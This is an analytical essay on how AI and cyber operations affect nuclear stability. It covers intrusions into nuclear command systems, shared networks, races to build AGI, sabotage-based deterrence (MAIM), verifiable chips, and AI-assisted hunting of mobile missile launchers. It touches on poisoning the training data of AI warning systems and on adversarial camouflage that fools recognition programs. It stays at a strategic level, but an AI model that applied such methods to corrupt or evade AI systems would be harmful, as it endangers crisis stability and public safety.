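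The argument depends on A's access working and on A trusting it. A routine software update could close the access without either side realising, and A cannot fully test a block on launch orders without risking discovery. A cautious leader would allow for possible failure and might remain deterred. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks most nuclear-armed states have some ability to penetrate NC3, but he also notes that remote access is operationally difficult to gain. There are very few unclassified examples of cyber attacks on nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, according to CSIS's *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, so public evidence cannot establish how often states succeed.

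Cyber threats can deter only in exceptional cases. If an attacker has planted devices deep inside a rival's hardware, the rival may be unable to remove them before the crisis ends, so the attacker could reveal them without losing access. A general reputation for skill may also discourage challenges without revealing any particular method.

### Spying that resembles preparation for attack

Intelligence services have defensive reasons to enter foreign networks. They may want to find out whether a rival is planning an attack, or to learn which flaws its hackers exploit and repair the same flaws at home. They must find a way in, extend their control and stay hidden. A saboteur would take the same steps and could add destructive code at the end. A defender who finds the intruder halfway through cannot tell whether it is spying or preparing sabotage.

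Ben Buchanan named this problem in his 2016 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. It resembles the most dangerous of Jervis's cases, in which offensive and defensive measures look alike and moving early brings an advantage. Gaining access to a network can take months or years, so a government that waits until a crisis will probably be too late. Even a state with purely defensive aims therefore has reason to enter its rivals' networks in peacetime, and rivals that discover the intrusion have reason to fear that it is preparing an attack.

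According to *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* (Johnson and Krabill, 2020), open sources suggest that Chinese analysts regard any intrusion into China's NC3, even for spying alone, as highly escalatory. Russian analysts tended to see their own network as more isolated and therefore safer. If both descriptions still hold, an American operation that Moscow would tolerate could alarm Beijing.

The record of actual reactions is more reassuring. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) reviews statistical studies, cases from conventional wars, wargames and survey experiments, and finds no sign that cyber operations are associated with more violent crises. Researchers have suggested that this is because the physical effects are usually small, or because people react less emotionally to code than to bombs. However, in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*,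 Buchanan (2017) disputes a related claim by the political scientist Joshua Rovner that states use cyber capabilities with little blowback. A government's calm response to stolen files is also weak evidence of how it would respond to an intruder in its launch system.

Johnson and Krabill describe AI software that learns a network's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. With better detection, fewer governments would be unaware that their deterrent was compromised, which is the situation Gartzke and Lindsay fear most. But better detection would also uncover more intruders whose purpose is unclear, possibly in the middle of a crisis. It is more likely to help stabilise a crisis if the defender can also remove the intruder and check what it changed.

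### Shared networks

Entanglement creates danger even when nobody intends to threaten nuclear forces. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), which Schneider quotes, Acton considers a conventional war between the United States and either China or Russia. Each side would have strong reasons to attack the other's communications and sensors, because conventional forces depend on them. Some of this equipment also serves nuclear forces, so as the war went on, the attacks could do serious unintended damage to the nuclear command systems of one or both sides.

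Acton stresses that the danger exists whichever side attacks. Analysts have often worried about American strikes on Chinese or Russian systems, but he thinks scholars have scarcely considered Chinese or Russian strikes on American ones since the Cold War. In either case, the victim may read the damage as the first stage of a nuclear attack. It may also decide to use its weapons, or to disperse them and delegate authority to fire, before its network deteriorates further.

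Cyber operations add the problem that an attacker may not know what a computer does. A team told to disable an air-defence server may not know that it also passes warnings to nuclear commanders. A military planner choosing a radar to bomb, by contrast, has usually studied what the radar is for.

Entanglement could also encourage restraint. Schneider cites work by Jon Lindsay and Joseph Nye suggesting that attackers may hold back when civilian and security functions depend on the same systems. The same might apply to nuclear functions, since an attacker who knows that a network carries launch orders has good reason to leave it alone. This restraint requires the attacker to know about the connection and to value avoiding nuclear war more than the military gain. The danger Acton describes arises when the attacker is unaware of the connection or willing to take the risk. Theory does not establish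 which situation is more common.

### How the shape of a network affects nuclear risk

Schneider argues that earlier writers reached contradictory conclusions because they paid too little attention to how networks are built. A network consists of nodes, such as sensors, computers or command posts, and the links between them. A node with many links is a hub. If messages have many possible routes, as on the internet, the network can lose many nodes at random and still work. If everything passes through a few hubs, losing one or two can bring down the whole network.

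States often have good reasons to accept that weakness. Hubs are efficient and make it easier to control who can issue an order, which matters a great deal for nuclear weapons. Spreading the same functions over many nodes costs more and can make control harder. Schneider considers this choice together with whether nuclear and conventional forces share the network.

| | Few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
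|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear and conventional functions entangled** | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| **Nuclear and conventional functions separate** | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient to cyber attack, but least efficient and most expensive |

Deliberate use means that a leader chooses to use nuclear weapons as part of a strategy. It is most likely when networks are separate and have few hubs, because an attacker can be fairly sure which system it is hitting and how much damage it will do. An attacker that can disable the hubs for long enough may think a first strike will go unanswered. The networks' owner can see the same weakness and may be tempted to strike first.

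If network hubs serve both nuclear and conventional forces, they become attractive targets in a conventional war. An attacker who only wants to blind the other side's aircraft may also blind its nuclear warning system, which can lead to inadvertent nuclear use.

With many shared nodes, no single attack does much damage, so both sides are less tempted to strike first. But the network becomes so complicated that neither side knows how a fault will spread. The main risk is then accidental nuclear use, caused by a mistaken order or a failed safety mechanism.

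### Early warning as a worked case

For much of the nuclear age, warning of a missile launch depended on a few satellites that rarely also had a conventional mission. This separate network with few nodes belongs in the cell for deliberate use. Destroying a few satellites would have been devastating, and an attacker would have known exactly what it was attacking.

The modern American network has many more sensors, and they serve both nuclear and conventional missions. The sensors alone would place the network in the cell for accidental use. To disable a large share of them, an attacker would need a separate way into each type. AI also helps the network keep working when some sensors fail, by combining data from the others. But the data goes to a few processing centres, where software analyses it for both kinds of mission. Because these centres are shared hubs, the network's most vulnerable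 part belongs in the cell for inadvertent use.

If an enemy in a regional war disabled one of these centres to stop it from guiding conventional strikes, nuclear commanders would lose part of their warning and might suspect that the enemy was hiding a missile launch.

If the owner gave nuclear warning its own processing centre, such a misunderstanding would be less likely, but anyone planning a first strike could easily identify the centre as a target. Spreading the analysis over many shared sites would make a disabling attack harder but the system more complex. The safest arrangement in the table, which has many separate sites used only for nuclear warning, is also the most expensive.

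Extra nodes protect a network only if they do not share the same flaw. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of breaking into any one node, and each attempt is independent. If it must disable both nodes in a two-node network, its chance of success is 4%. If it must disable at least six out of ten, its chance is about 0.6%. But if all ten nodes run the same vulnerable software, finding one flaw gives access to them all, and the chance returns to 20%. Schneider makes a related point about weapons that share navigation systems or semiconductors. AI that finds software flaws could therefore matter most where armed forces have standardised their equipment, though how well it finds them needs to be tested.

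Her theory is a set of hypotheses, and the table ranks risks without measuring them. Real networks also mix the four types, as the warning network does, so how an analyst classifies a country depends on which part of its network seems most important. Testing the theory would require details of network design that governments keep secret.

### Attacks on trust in data

Schneider compares three ways of attacking a processing centre. The first is to shut off its electricity or cooling, but the centre should have generators and other backups, so the effect would probably be brief. The second is to interfere with the cables and radio links that connect the centre to the outside, but this often requires physical access or a position close to the signal. The third is to alter the data while the centre appears to work normally.

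She considers attacks on data the most dangerous. Software can discard a false report from one sensor after comparing it with reports from the others, but a small change to the data or algorithm inside a hub can affect everything commanders see. Once operators discover the change, they may also stop trusting correct information. AI makes this worse when operators cannot easily check a system's conclusions because they do not understand how it reached them. Johnson and Krabill also describe data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a system learns from, so that the system may contain the error from its first day in service.

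Time pressure makes checking even harder. Johnson and Krabill report that operators at the North American Aerospace Defense Command have less than three minutes to assess the first signs of an attack. If governments respond to the cyber threat by raising alert levels or letting local commanders fire, even a minor fault could have serious consequences.

Schneider also calls command posts the most dangerous vulnerabilities, which seems to conflict with her claim about data. The two claims are consistent if the one about command posts concerns the consequences of a successful attack and the one about data also considers how likely success is. An attack that cut a leader off from the nuclear forces would create the strongest incentive for a deliberate first strike, but would be extremely difficult to carry out. Corrupting data is easier and could still cause a disaster.

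Her conclusion depends on how people behave when they distrust their warning data. Her own evidence gives some reason for optimism, since people have so far tended to be very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspect a cyber cause. An officer who distrusts the data may refuse to act on a false warning, but may also ignore a true one, which would weaken deterrence without causing an accidental launch. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame to test how players use and respond to such cyber vulnerabilities.

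### Why a weakening state may attack

The theories above concern attacks that exploit an existing weakness. A state may also attack because it expects to be much weaker later. Its rival may promise to treat it fairly, but nothing will force the rival to keep that promise once it is stronger. This is another kind of commitment problem, and it can lead to a preventive attack even if both governments would prefer a lasting settlement.

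Suppose two states are in a dispute over something worth 100 to each. State A would have a 60% chance of winning a war today, and each side would suffer losses of 15. A can therefore expect 60 − 15 = 45 from fighting now. If A waits, state B's advances in AI will cut A's chance of winning to 20%. B could then expect 80 − 15 = 65 from a war, so it would reject any settlement that gave it less, leaving A with at most 35. A does better by attacking now, although an equal division that lasted would leave both states better off than a war today.

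In this example, A has reason to attack because its chance of winning falls by 40 points, which exceeds the two sides' combined war costs of 30. If each side's war costs were 50, the total would be 100 and A would have no reason to attack. The model assumes that A knows how far it will fall behind and that B cannot compensate A in advance.

This helps to explain why a preventive war between states with secure nuclear forces makes little sense. Such a war would be so destructive that almost no expected loss of power would justify it. Sabotage is easier to justify because it may do the attacker little harm, especially if the victim cannot prove who was responsible. A government that would never start a war over a rival's AI project might still damage the project's computers. Sabotage may only delay the project, though, and the victim may retaliate.

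A lagging state would have an especially strong motive for preventive attack if its rival's AI lead could eliminate its second-strike capability. Its ability to retaliate protects it if it attacks a data centre today, but it loses that protection if it waits until the leader can disarm it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race for this reason. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. They think war is particularly plausible if the leading state will not or cannot credibly commit not to dominate others.

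### Whether the loser would lose everything

How much a state would fear falling behind in the race to build AGI depends on what AGI could do to nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that this effect matters more than who builds AGI first. They reason that the winner will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, but that the race is dangerous whoever wins if deterrence does not survive.

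Goldstein and Salib are unsure which will happen. Nuclear weapons use old and fairly simple technology, and they say the weapons cannot be hacked directly because they are not networked. Submarines hide under hundreds of feet of moving water that interferes with sound. But an advanced AI system might break into the equipment that transmits launch orders. Their claim about hacking also needs some qualification, because Schneider describes supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with components before they reach the weapon.

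Goldstein and Salib, like Pimpale, expect that a threatened state might let more people order a launch. Some states might also build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. A weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. Missile defence would be useless against this threat because the weapons would not be launched. All these measures would make an accidental or unauthorised detonation more likely.

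Even if nuclear deterrence holds, a state that loses the AI race would lose a great deal, because the winner could use its conventional superiority in places where the loser's nuclear threats are not credible. Goldstein and Salib doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. But the losing state could still defend its own territory. A government that believes this has a much weaker reason for preventive attack than one that expects to be defenseless against the winner.

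### Racing when everyone shares the risk

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, presents a model in which states do not slow down even if AGI could cause a catastrophe, contrary to a common assumption. "Preemption" in the title means deploying AGI before a rival does and does not involve an attack.

Two players decide whether to deploy. The one that goes first pays a development cost and, if the system is safe, receives most of its value. If the system is unsafe, both players suffer the same catastrophe, whichever of them deployed it. Tan finds the value of AGI at which going first and coming second are equally attractive:

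V = I / [π(1 − 2S)]

Here I is the development cost, π is the chance that the system is safe, and S is the share of the benefits that goes to the player who comes second. A player has reason to deploy once AGI is worth more than its development cost divided by the chance of safety. This threshold is higher if the second player also gets a share. The harm from a catastrophe, D, cancels out when a player compares going first with coming second, because both players bear it equally.

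Suppose development costs 10, the chance of safety is 50%, the loser gets nothing and a catastrophe costs each player 100. A player will then deploy if AGI is worth more than 20. If it is worth 60, a player who deploys expects 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, and a player who lets the other deploy expects −50. Deploying is the better choice even though its expected value is negative, and that value becomes positive only if AGI is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, here from 20 to 120, the "suicide region". If the cost of a catastrophe rises to 1,000, the upper threshold rises to 1,020, but the lower one stays at 20.

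Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that waits survives and avoids D as long as its rival also waits. D therefore counts only against striking, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI model, waiting does not provide this safety because the rival is expected to deploy anyway.

The result depends on that expectation. If both players waited, each would score zero, which is better than −30. If a player in the example is unsure whether its rival will deploy, its expected loss from waiting is 50 multiplied by the chance that the rival deploys. Deploying first therefore makes sense only if that chance is above 60%. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000, the chance would have to be above 96%. So the size of the catastrophe does restrain a player that thinks its rival might wait, much as Schelling's players hold back when they think an attack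 is unlikely.

Tan defends his assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way. He acknowledges that when Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the choice before a race begins, they find that cooperation can be stable if the harm from unsafe AGI outweighs the advantage of going first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the idea that a rival is certain to race, and add that a state's own behaviour affects what its rival does. The dispute is partly about what American and Chinese leaders intend, which is a factual question that a formal model can't resolve.

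The assumption that the loser gets nothing is also questionable. If the loser kept 40% of the benefits, the threshold in the example would rise from 20 to 100. A secure nuclear arsenal might have a similar effect, because it would prevent the winner from taking everything. Tan proposes agreements to share the benefits. He also proposes requiring developers to post a bond that they would forfeit if they deployed without a safety certificate, although he admits that no one could post enough to cover the ruin of the world.

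Beliefs about safety can make the race worse. If a government thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, deploying first seems to reduce the danger. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, deploying first reduces the government's expected loss by 10 by its own estimate, enough to offset the development cost. If both governments think they are the more careful one, both will hurry, and they will hurry more if they fear a catastrophe more.

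Tan does not model sabotage, but adding it shows how a race could lead to preventive attack. In the original example, a player loses 30 by deploying and 50 by letting its rival deploy. If the player could stop the rival's project at a loss of 20 and then not deploy its own, it would do better than with either choice. The worse the catastrophe, the more the player gains from sabotage.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

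*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes basing deterrence on that threat of sabotage, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals disable the project. Each state expects this, so none makes the attempt.

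Rivals would have two reasons to intervene. The state might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone. Or it might keep control and gain what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly, in which it could overcome other states' nuclear deterrents by tracking their submarines and mobile launchers or by intercepting their missiles. A rival could respond with covert operations to degrade the AI's training, and ultimately with physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy and say MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

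The threat of sabotage only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation punishes an attacker after the damage is done, and a government might prefer not to carry it out. Sabotage stops the project from succeeding, so it is closer to deterrence by denial. A rival that fears domination would often want to carry out the sabotage, which makes the threat easier to believe. But the same motive makes it harder for a state to trust that it will be left alone if it holds back, and deterrence needs that reassurance as well as the threat.

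Gartzke and Lindsay's argument implies that a government cannot prove it has access to a rival's data centre without helping the rival remove that access. If the government keeps its access secret, the rival may underestimate the threat and go ahead with its AI project. Missiles are visible and make a clearer threat, but using them against a nuclear-armed state could start a war. The proposal therefore relies on cyber attacks to limit the risk of war and on physical attacks to make the threat believable.

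To make the arrangement safer, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree on clear escalation ladders, which set out responses in order from mild to severe. They would also place data centres far from cities, which would reduce deaths from an attack, and make them more transparent to rivals. Escalation ladders could reduce misunderstanding, but only if governments can agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. That is hard because the same computers can train commercial products and military systems. Hendrycks and colleagues class defining such thresholds and monitoring rival projects as "wicked" problems, which have no clear technical solution.

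Transparency could also have mixed effects. Tan's analysis suggests that reliable monitoring would calm a race while everyone could see that AGI was far off. Under MAIM, it would help states avoid unnecessary sabotage at that stage. Near the end, however, a state that learned its rival was about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system of its own or, under MAIM, attack instead.

Entanglement adds a risk to MAIM. Schneider notes that the move to cloud computing is concentrating nuclear intelligence in large data centres. If a state developed AI and analysed nuclear warnings in the same place, an attack meant to stop the AI development could also interrupt the warning analysis. Keeping the two apart would be a sensible precaution whether or not one supports MAIM.

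Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic to deterrence than to racing and allow that carefully designed deterrence measures might be a workable alternative, but they put more emphasis on international cooperation. They also question whether winning the race would allow complete domination. If it would not, rivals would have less reason to sabotage the leader, and MAIM would be less necessary and less likely to work as described.

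The argument that MAIM is stable therefore depends on factual assumptions that its logic cannot prove. Rivals must be able to detect a dangerous project in time and stop it with fewer resources than its owner would need to protect or rebuild it. The owner must also believe that rivals can do this, and must not respond with a wider war.

### Promises that rivals could check

Preventive attack is less tempting if the leading state can make promises that others can verify. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explore giving each AI chip a separate processor that could make verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. States could use such chips to support agreements on AI development, including guarantees meant to preserve the balance of power.

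A government would have to trust that its rival had not hidden a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries could design the chips together, or that each bloc could supply its own processor and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Inspectors would also test a random sample of chips. If they tested one chip in every thousand, they would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. But stealing a powerful model might require only one compromised chip, which the same sampling would have a 0.1% chance of finding. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose several other protections, including supervising factories and tracking chips.

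Such a system would help with the commitment problem only if it were in place before one state gained a decisive lead and that state could not abandon it afterwards. A lagging state would also need to believe that its rival had no large stock of unregistered chips. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for such violations, so even this alternative to sabotage would depend partly on spying that the other side might mistake for preparation to attack.

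## Technical studies of finding mobile launchers and monitoring nuclear sites

The damage a state would suffer after striking first depends partly on how many of its rival's land-based missiles it could find and destroy. Missiles in silos are easy to find and have become much easier to destroy. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance now, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. If their errors were independent, two such warheads would have had a 17% chance in 1985 and would have a 99% chance now. Mobile launchers avoid this danger as long as the attacker doesn't know where they are, so most studies of AI and land-based missiles are about finding them.

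### From detection to impact

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to complete five steps:

1. detect a vehicle with a satellite, drone or other sensor,
2. recognise it as a launcher,
3. keep track of it as it moves,
4. pass its position to a weapon and get approval to fire, and
5. hit it before it moves out of the weapon's reach.

AI helps most with recognizing launchers. Defense One's *The Increasingly Automated Hunt for Mobile Missile Launchers* (2016) describes a $10 million project by US intelligence agencies to train computers to pick out launcher-shaped objects in images from satellites, aircraft and drones. The programs only had to work well enough to alert human analysts to possible launchers. AI can also help track them by combining radar images with intercepted radio signals and other data. It can learn from years of images which roads and shelters a missile unit prefers,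 so searchers know where to look first.

AI can do much less about the physical limits. A satellite can image a place only when its orbit passes over it, and a ridge can block a radar's view of the valley behind. Finding a target with AI also doesn't shorten the missile's flight to it. If Pimpale's forecast of much cheaper hardware is correct, a state could afford more satellites, which would shorten the gaps between passes.

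These limits matter because a launcher keeps moving while the attacker prepares. If it travels at speed v for time t, it can be anywhere within a circle of area π(vt)². At 30 km/h, the circle grows as follows:

| Time since last known position | Greatest distance travelled | Area that may contain the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 km | about 20 square km |
| 14 minutes | 7 km | about 154 square km |
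| 30 minutes | 15 km | about 707 square km |

The area a launcher could have reached grows with the square of the delay, so cutting the delay from 30 minutes to 5 makes it 36 times smaller. If a nuclear warhead would wreck any launcher within 3 km, one warhead would cover the 5-minute circle, but the 30-minute circle would need at least 25. The real numbers would be lower because heavy launchers mostly have to stay on roads. By comparison, a program that recognises 99% of launchers instead of 90% finds only a tenth more.

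Faster recognition also shortens the delay. Suppose analysts need 20 minutes to find a launcher in an image, officers need 5 minutes to approve an attack, and the missile takes 14 minutes to arrive. The launcher could then be anywhere in an area of about 1,195 square km. If AI cut the analysts' time to 1 minute, the area would shrink by nearly three-quarters, to about 314 square km. Even if analysis and approval took no time, the launcher could still be anywhere in an area of 154 square km when the missile arrived. An armed drone already circling nearby would remove most of the flight time, but only an attacker that controls the air can keep one there.

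A disarming strike also needs all five steps to work against every launcher. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the attacker has a 59% chance of destroying a given launcher. Perfect recognition would raise this to only 66% if the other steps stayed at 90%. Even with a 99% success rate at every step, the attacker would have a 37% chance of destroying all 20 launchers in a force of 20. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) identifies scale and robustness as key hurdles, since an attacker must find and track all of a country's mobile systems in the time available.

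### Radar satellites over North Korea

Lieber and Press argue that better sensors are eroding the protection launchers get from hiding. They grant that finding mobile forces remains a major challenge, but think hiding them is harder than ever. Their best-known illustration is a hypothetical search for North Korea's launchers that relies on radar satellites, which can produce images at night and through cloud.

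Loss (2019), *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle*, a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, cites estimates that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90% of North Korea's roads, with up to 50 passes a day. The paper also cites an estimate that four drones flying outside North Korean airspace and four inside it could watch about 97% of the roads continuously.

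The drones add more than the difference between 90% and 97%, because they could watch continuously and follow a launcher between passes. Fifty evenly spaced passes would come about 29 minutes apart, long enough for a launcher at 30 km/h to reach any road within an area of about 650 square km. But the drones would have to survive over or near a hostile country, and launchers could still hide on the remaining 3% of roads. If ten launchers were scattered at random over the road network, there would be a 74% chance that all ten were on roads the drones could see. That chance would be lower if North Korean crews worked out which roads were hidden, because they would go there on purpose.

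Loss's main objection is that Lieber and Press treat a launcher as found once it appears in a sensor's images, which leaves out the work of telling it apart from every other vehicle in them. He accepts this as a reasonable simplification for showing what sensors can do, but it omits the step where an attacker would most need AI.

The hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in 1991 shows how hard it can be to identify mobile launchers. The American-led coalition flew about 1,500 air strikes against them in 43 days. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed around 20 more. The official US survey of the air war, which Loss quotes, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of the objects hit seem to have been decoys, or vehicles such as tanker trucks that looked the same as launchers on both infrared and radar.

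Before the 2003 war, fifteen American intelligence agencies and commands mapped the roads and hiding places that Scud crews might use. No Scuds appeared, so nobody learned how much the preparation would have helped.

### Why recognition is difficult

Image-recognition programs learn from examples, and Loss points out that examples of launchers are scarce while pictures of other vehicles are plentiful. A program trained to maximize accuracy may learn to label almost every vehicle "not a launcher". If 50 of a country's 100,000 large vehicles were launchers, a program that never reported one would be right 99.95% of the time but would miss all 50.

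If a better program classified 99% of launchers and 99% of other vehicles correctly, it would identify about 50 launchers but also mistake about 1,000 other vehicles for launchers. Roughly one report in 21 would be correct. The list would be very helpful to an analyst who would otherwise have to look at 100,000 vehicles, but a commander could not use it for targeting.

Combining sensors can shorten the list. If a second sensor has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, and the program reports only vehicles that both sensors classify as launchers, it reports about 49 launchers and 10 ordinary vehicles. Decoys spoil this improvement because they can fool both sensors, as in Iraq.

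Developers can add artificial pictures of launchers to the training data, but Loss warns that the program may then mistake ordinary trucks for launchers because the trucks resemble the artificial ones. He also argues that more detailed images can cause errors if a program cannot ignore irrelevant details. This objection is now weaker than his others because image recognition has improved a great deal since 2019. However, real examples are still scarce, and an opponent can still change the appearance of its vehicles.

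Loss concludes that AI will not provide the certainty a disarming strike requires, because a system that performs well in simulations may not perform well on new data. He accepts that AI might still be good enough for damage limitation if leaders already believed a nuclear attack was coming, as the threshold model also implies.

### Models of China's mobile missiles

China is a harder target than North Korea because it is much larger. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) analysed the DF-31, a long-range missile that China carries on trucks. He estimated, partly from published photographs, that the loaded launcher weighs about 55.7 tonnes. Chinese rules allowed up to 56.1 tonnes for such vehicles, so it could use ordinary roads. Li suspects that China accepted a shorter range and a smaller warhead to make this possible.

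Li then asked whether about 20 launchers could survive if the United States knew where they were when it fired. He assumed that they were already moving and that American submarine missiles would take 14 minutes to arrive. These and other assumptions favoured China, but he still found that the United States could destroy all 20. Its submarines carried 1,632 warheads of one type alone, more than 80 for each launcher, so it could cover the whole area each launcher might have reached. The missiles' flight time therefore protects a small force much less when the attacker has many warheads.

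The launchers' survival therefore depends on the attacker not knowing where they start. Li considers having China move them occasionally in peacetime and hide them at new sites. He doubts that the space radar the United States was then proposing could track them continuously if China took fairly simple countermeasures. He concludes that neither country could be fully confident of an advantage.

*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. That ability was "far from assured" in all three years. Wu infers that China considers its deterrent effective with much less certainty of retaliation than many Western strategists think necessary. In a 2019 talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, he said the United States was highly unlikely to be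 able to push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity.

CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On*, published after Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, applies Wu's model to China's forces in 2025 and to a possible force in 2035. It assumes that in a crisis China's launchers leave their bases for underground sites, which gives American surveillance several chances to detect them.

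| Chinese missiles | Expected result of an American first strike |
|---|---|
| In silos, 2025 | None survive |
| In silos, 2035 | No more than 2 or 3 survive, even if China fills its new silos with armed missiles |
| On mobile launchers, peacetime | Very few survive unless China changes how it disperses them |
| On mobile launchers, high alert, 2030s | At most 22 launchers survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads |

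The silo results assume that China doesn't launch its missiles while the attack is on its way. The figure of 22 launchers assumes that American surveillance keeps improving and that China expects some of its warheads to fail.

Thirty surviving warheads of 425 kilotons each would devastate American cities. But some supporters of missile defence want future systems to stop an attack of about that size, so even that many might not reassure Beijing. Wu's forecast is consistent with the new figures, because he expected China to keep only an uncertain deterrent.

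The weakest part of the calculation is the chance of detection, which comes from Wu's 2020 study and has not been measured in a real search. Small changes in it have large effects on how many launchers survive. If an attacker could destroy 80% of 100 launchers, 20 would survive, but at 60%, 40 would. CSIS does not claim to have measured what AI adds, so its figures show how much the outcome depends on surveillance but not how much AI improves that surveillance.

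CSIS also warns the United States against trying to exploit China's weakness. If the United States kept half its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia, a strike on China would use too many of the rest. American cruise missiles lack the range to reach silos deep inside China, and the United States could not count on controlling the air long enough for drones to circle over roads.

Israel had good conditions for hunting mobile launchers in Iran in 2025. It had prepared for years, placed spies in Iran's military organisations and smuggled in attack drones. It claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's prewar force. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves and only tens in later ones. If the claim is accurate, Israel's hunt was far more successful than the Scud hunt. But two-thirds of the launchers remained, which would have been disastrous if Iran's missiles had carried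 nuclear warheads. The public record does not show how much of the success came from AI and how much from spies and commandos.

### Hiding from machines

A launcher's owner can respond to each improvement in the search. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together. Lieber himself told Inside Science that North Korea would find countermeasures to whatever the United States developed.

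The easiest countermeasure is to hide when a satellite passes. Satellite images showed a North Korean rocket on its launch pad in December 2012. Before a later launch, crews kept the rocket hidden when satellites were overhead, according to Space Daily's *The eyes in the sky over North Korea*. Hiding becomes harder as the number of satellites grows. Wilson (2021) reports that the satellite company Maxar planned to revisit some places up to 40 times a day. Arms Control Wonk's *SinpoSatBot Post Mortem* describes a simulation of satellite passes over a North Korean missile site and finds that frequent passes by lower-resolution satellites made concealment much harder. But the simulation used public data on orbits, so a missile unit could run the same calculation to plan its movements, though it would not know where every secret satellite or drone was.

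Decoys force the attacker to choose between wasting weapons and missing launchers. Suppose a state has 20 real launchers and 80 decoys, and the attacker's program classifies each of them correctly nine times out of ten. An attacker who relies on the program will, on average, fire at 18 real launchers and 8 decoys and overlook two real launchers. The chance that it overlooks none is about 12%. To be sure of targeting every launcher, it must attack all 100 objects, so the program no longer helps it choose targets. Decoys lose this advantage if the attacker can watch them continuously from the day they leave the factory, or if they lack the fuel trucks and guards that accompany a real launcher.

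Tunnels hide a launcher from every camera and interrupt tracking, because the attacker has to wait to see which exit the launcher uses. Pimpale thinks a state could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. But tunnel entrances are fixed, so an attacker may locate them in peacetime. CSIS notes that the United States has shown it can hit deeply buried sites or block access to them with conventional weapons. Tunnels therefore protect launchers best when there are many of them and the attacker doesn't know which are occupied.

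Jamming works against radar satellites because the echo that returns to orbit is weak, and a transmitter on the ground can drown it out. But jamming also alerts the satellite's owner that someone in the area may have something to hide. To avoid revealing where its launchers are, a state would have to jam large areas, including many with no launchers.

Some camouflage is designed to mislead recognition programs. A pattern that means nothing to a person can make a program overlook a vehicle or mislabel it. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) discusses such threats to AI analysis of satellite images and cites research on patterned patches that defeat aerial detectors. Loss suggests the simpler method of changing a launcher's outline so that it no longer matches the images used to train the program. An intruder could also corrupt the training data, as Johnson and Krabill describe for warning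 systems.

Special camouflage is promising but hard to rely on. Its designers may not know which program the attacker uses, and a pattern that works in ordinary photographs may do nothing against radar or infrared sensors. They also cannot easily find out whether it has worked, because the attacker will not tell them. Loss adds that launchers still have to receive orders and travel with support vehicles, both of which other sensors could detect. He expects the balance to shift towards great powers, which can afford more kinds of sensor and know the countermeasures better.

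Press (2023) agrees in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that hiding is getting harder. He reasons that machine learning is good at finding faint patterns in large amounts of data, and that it will improve with more data and faster processors. Edward Geist presents the main opposing view in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that AI can help the hider as much as the seeker. A hider could use AI to choose routes and make decoys behave like real units.

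Geist's argument is strongest where the attacker needs certainty, because the launchers' owner only has to create doubt about a few of them. It is weaker for damage limitation, since an attacker who accepts some retaliation can ignore the launchers it is unsure about and still destroy much of the force. Press reports that even sceptics of AI concede that the people who operate nuclear forces will become less confident that those forces would survive an attack. AI could therefore make the attacker less sure of its target list and the owner less sure of its camouflage.

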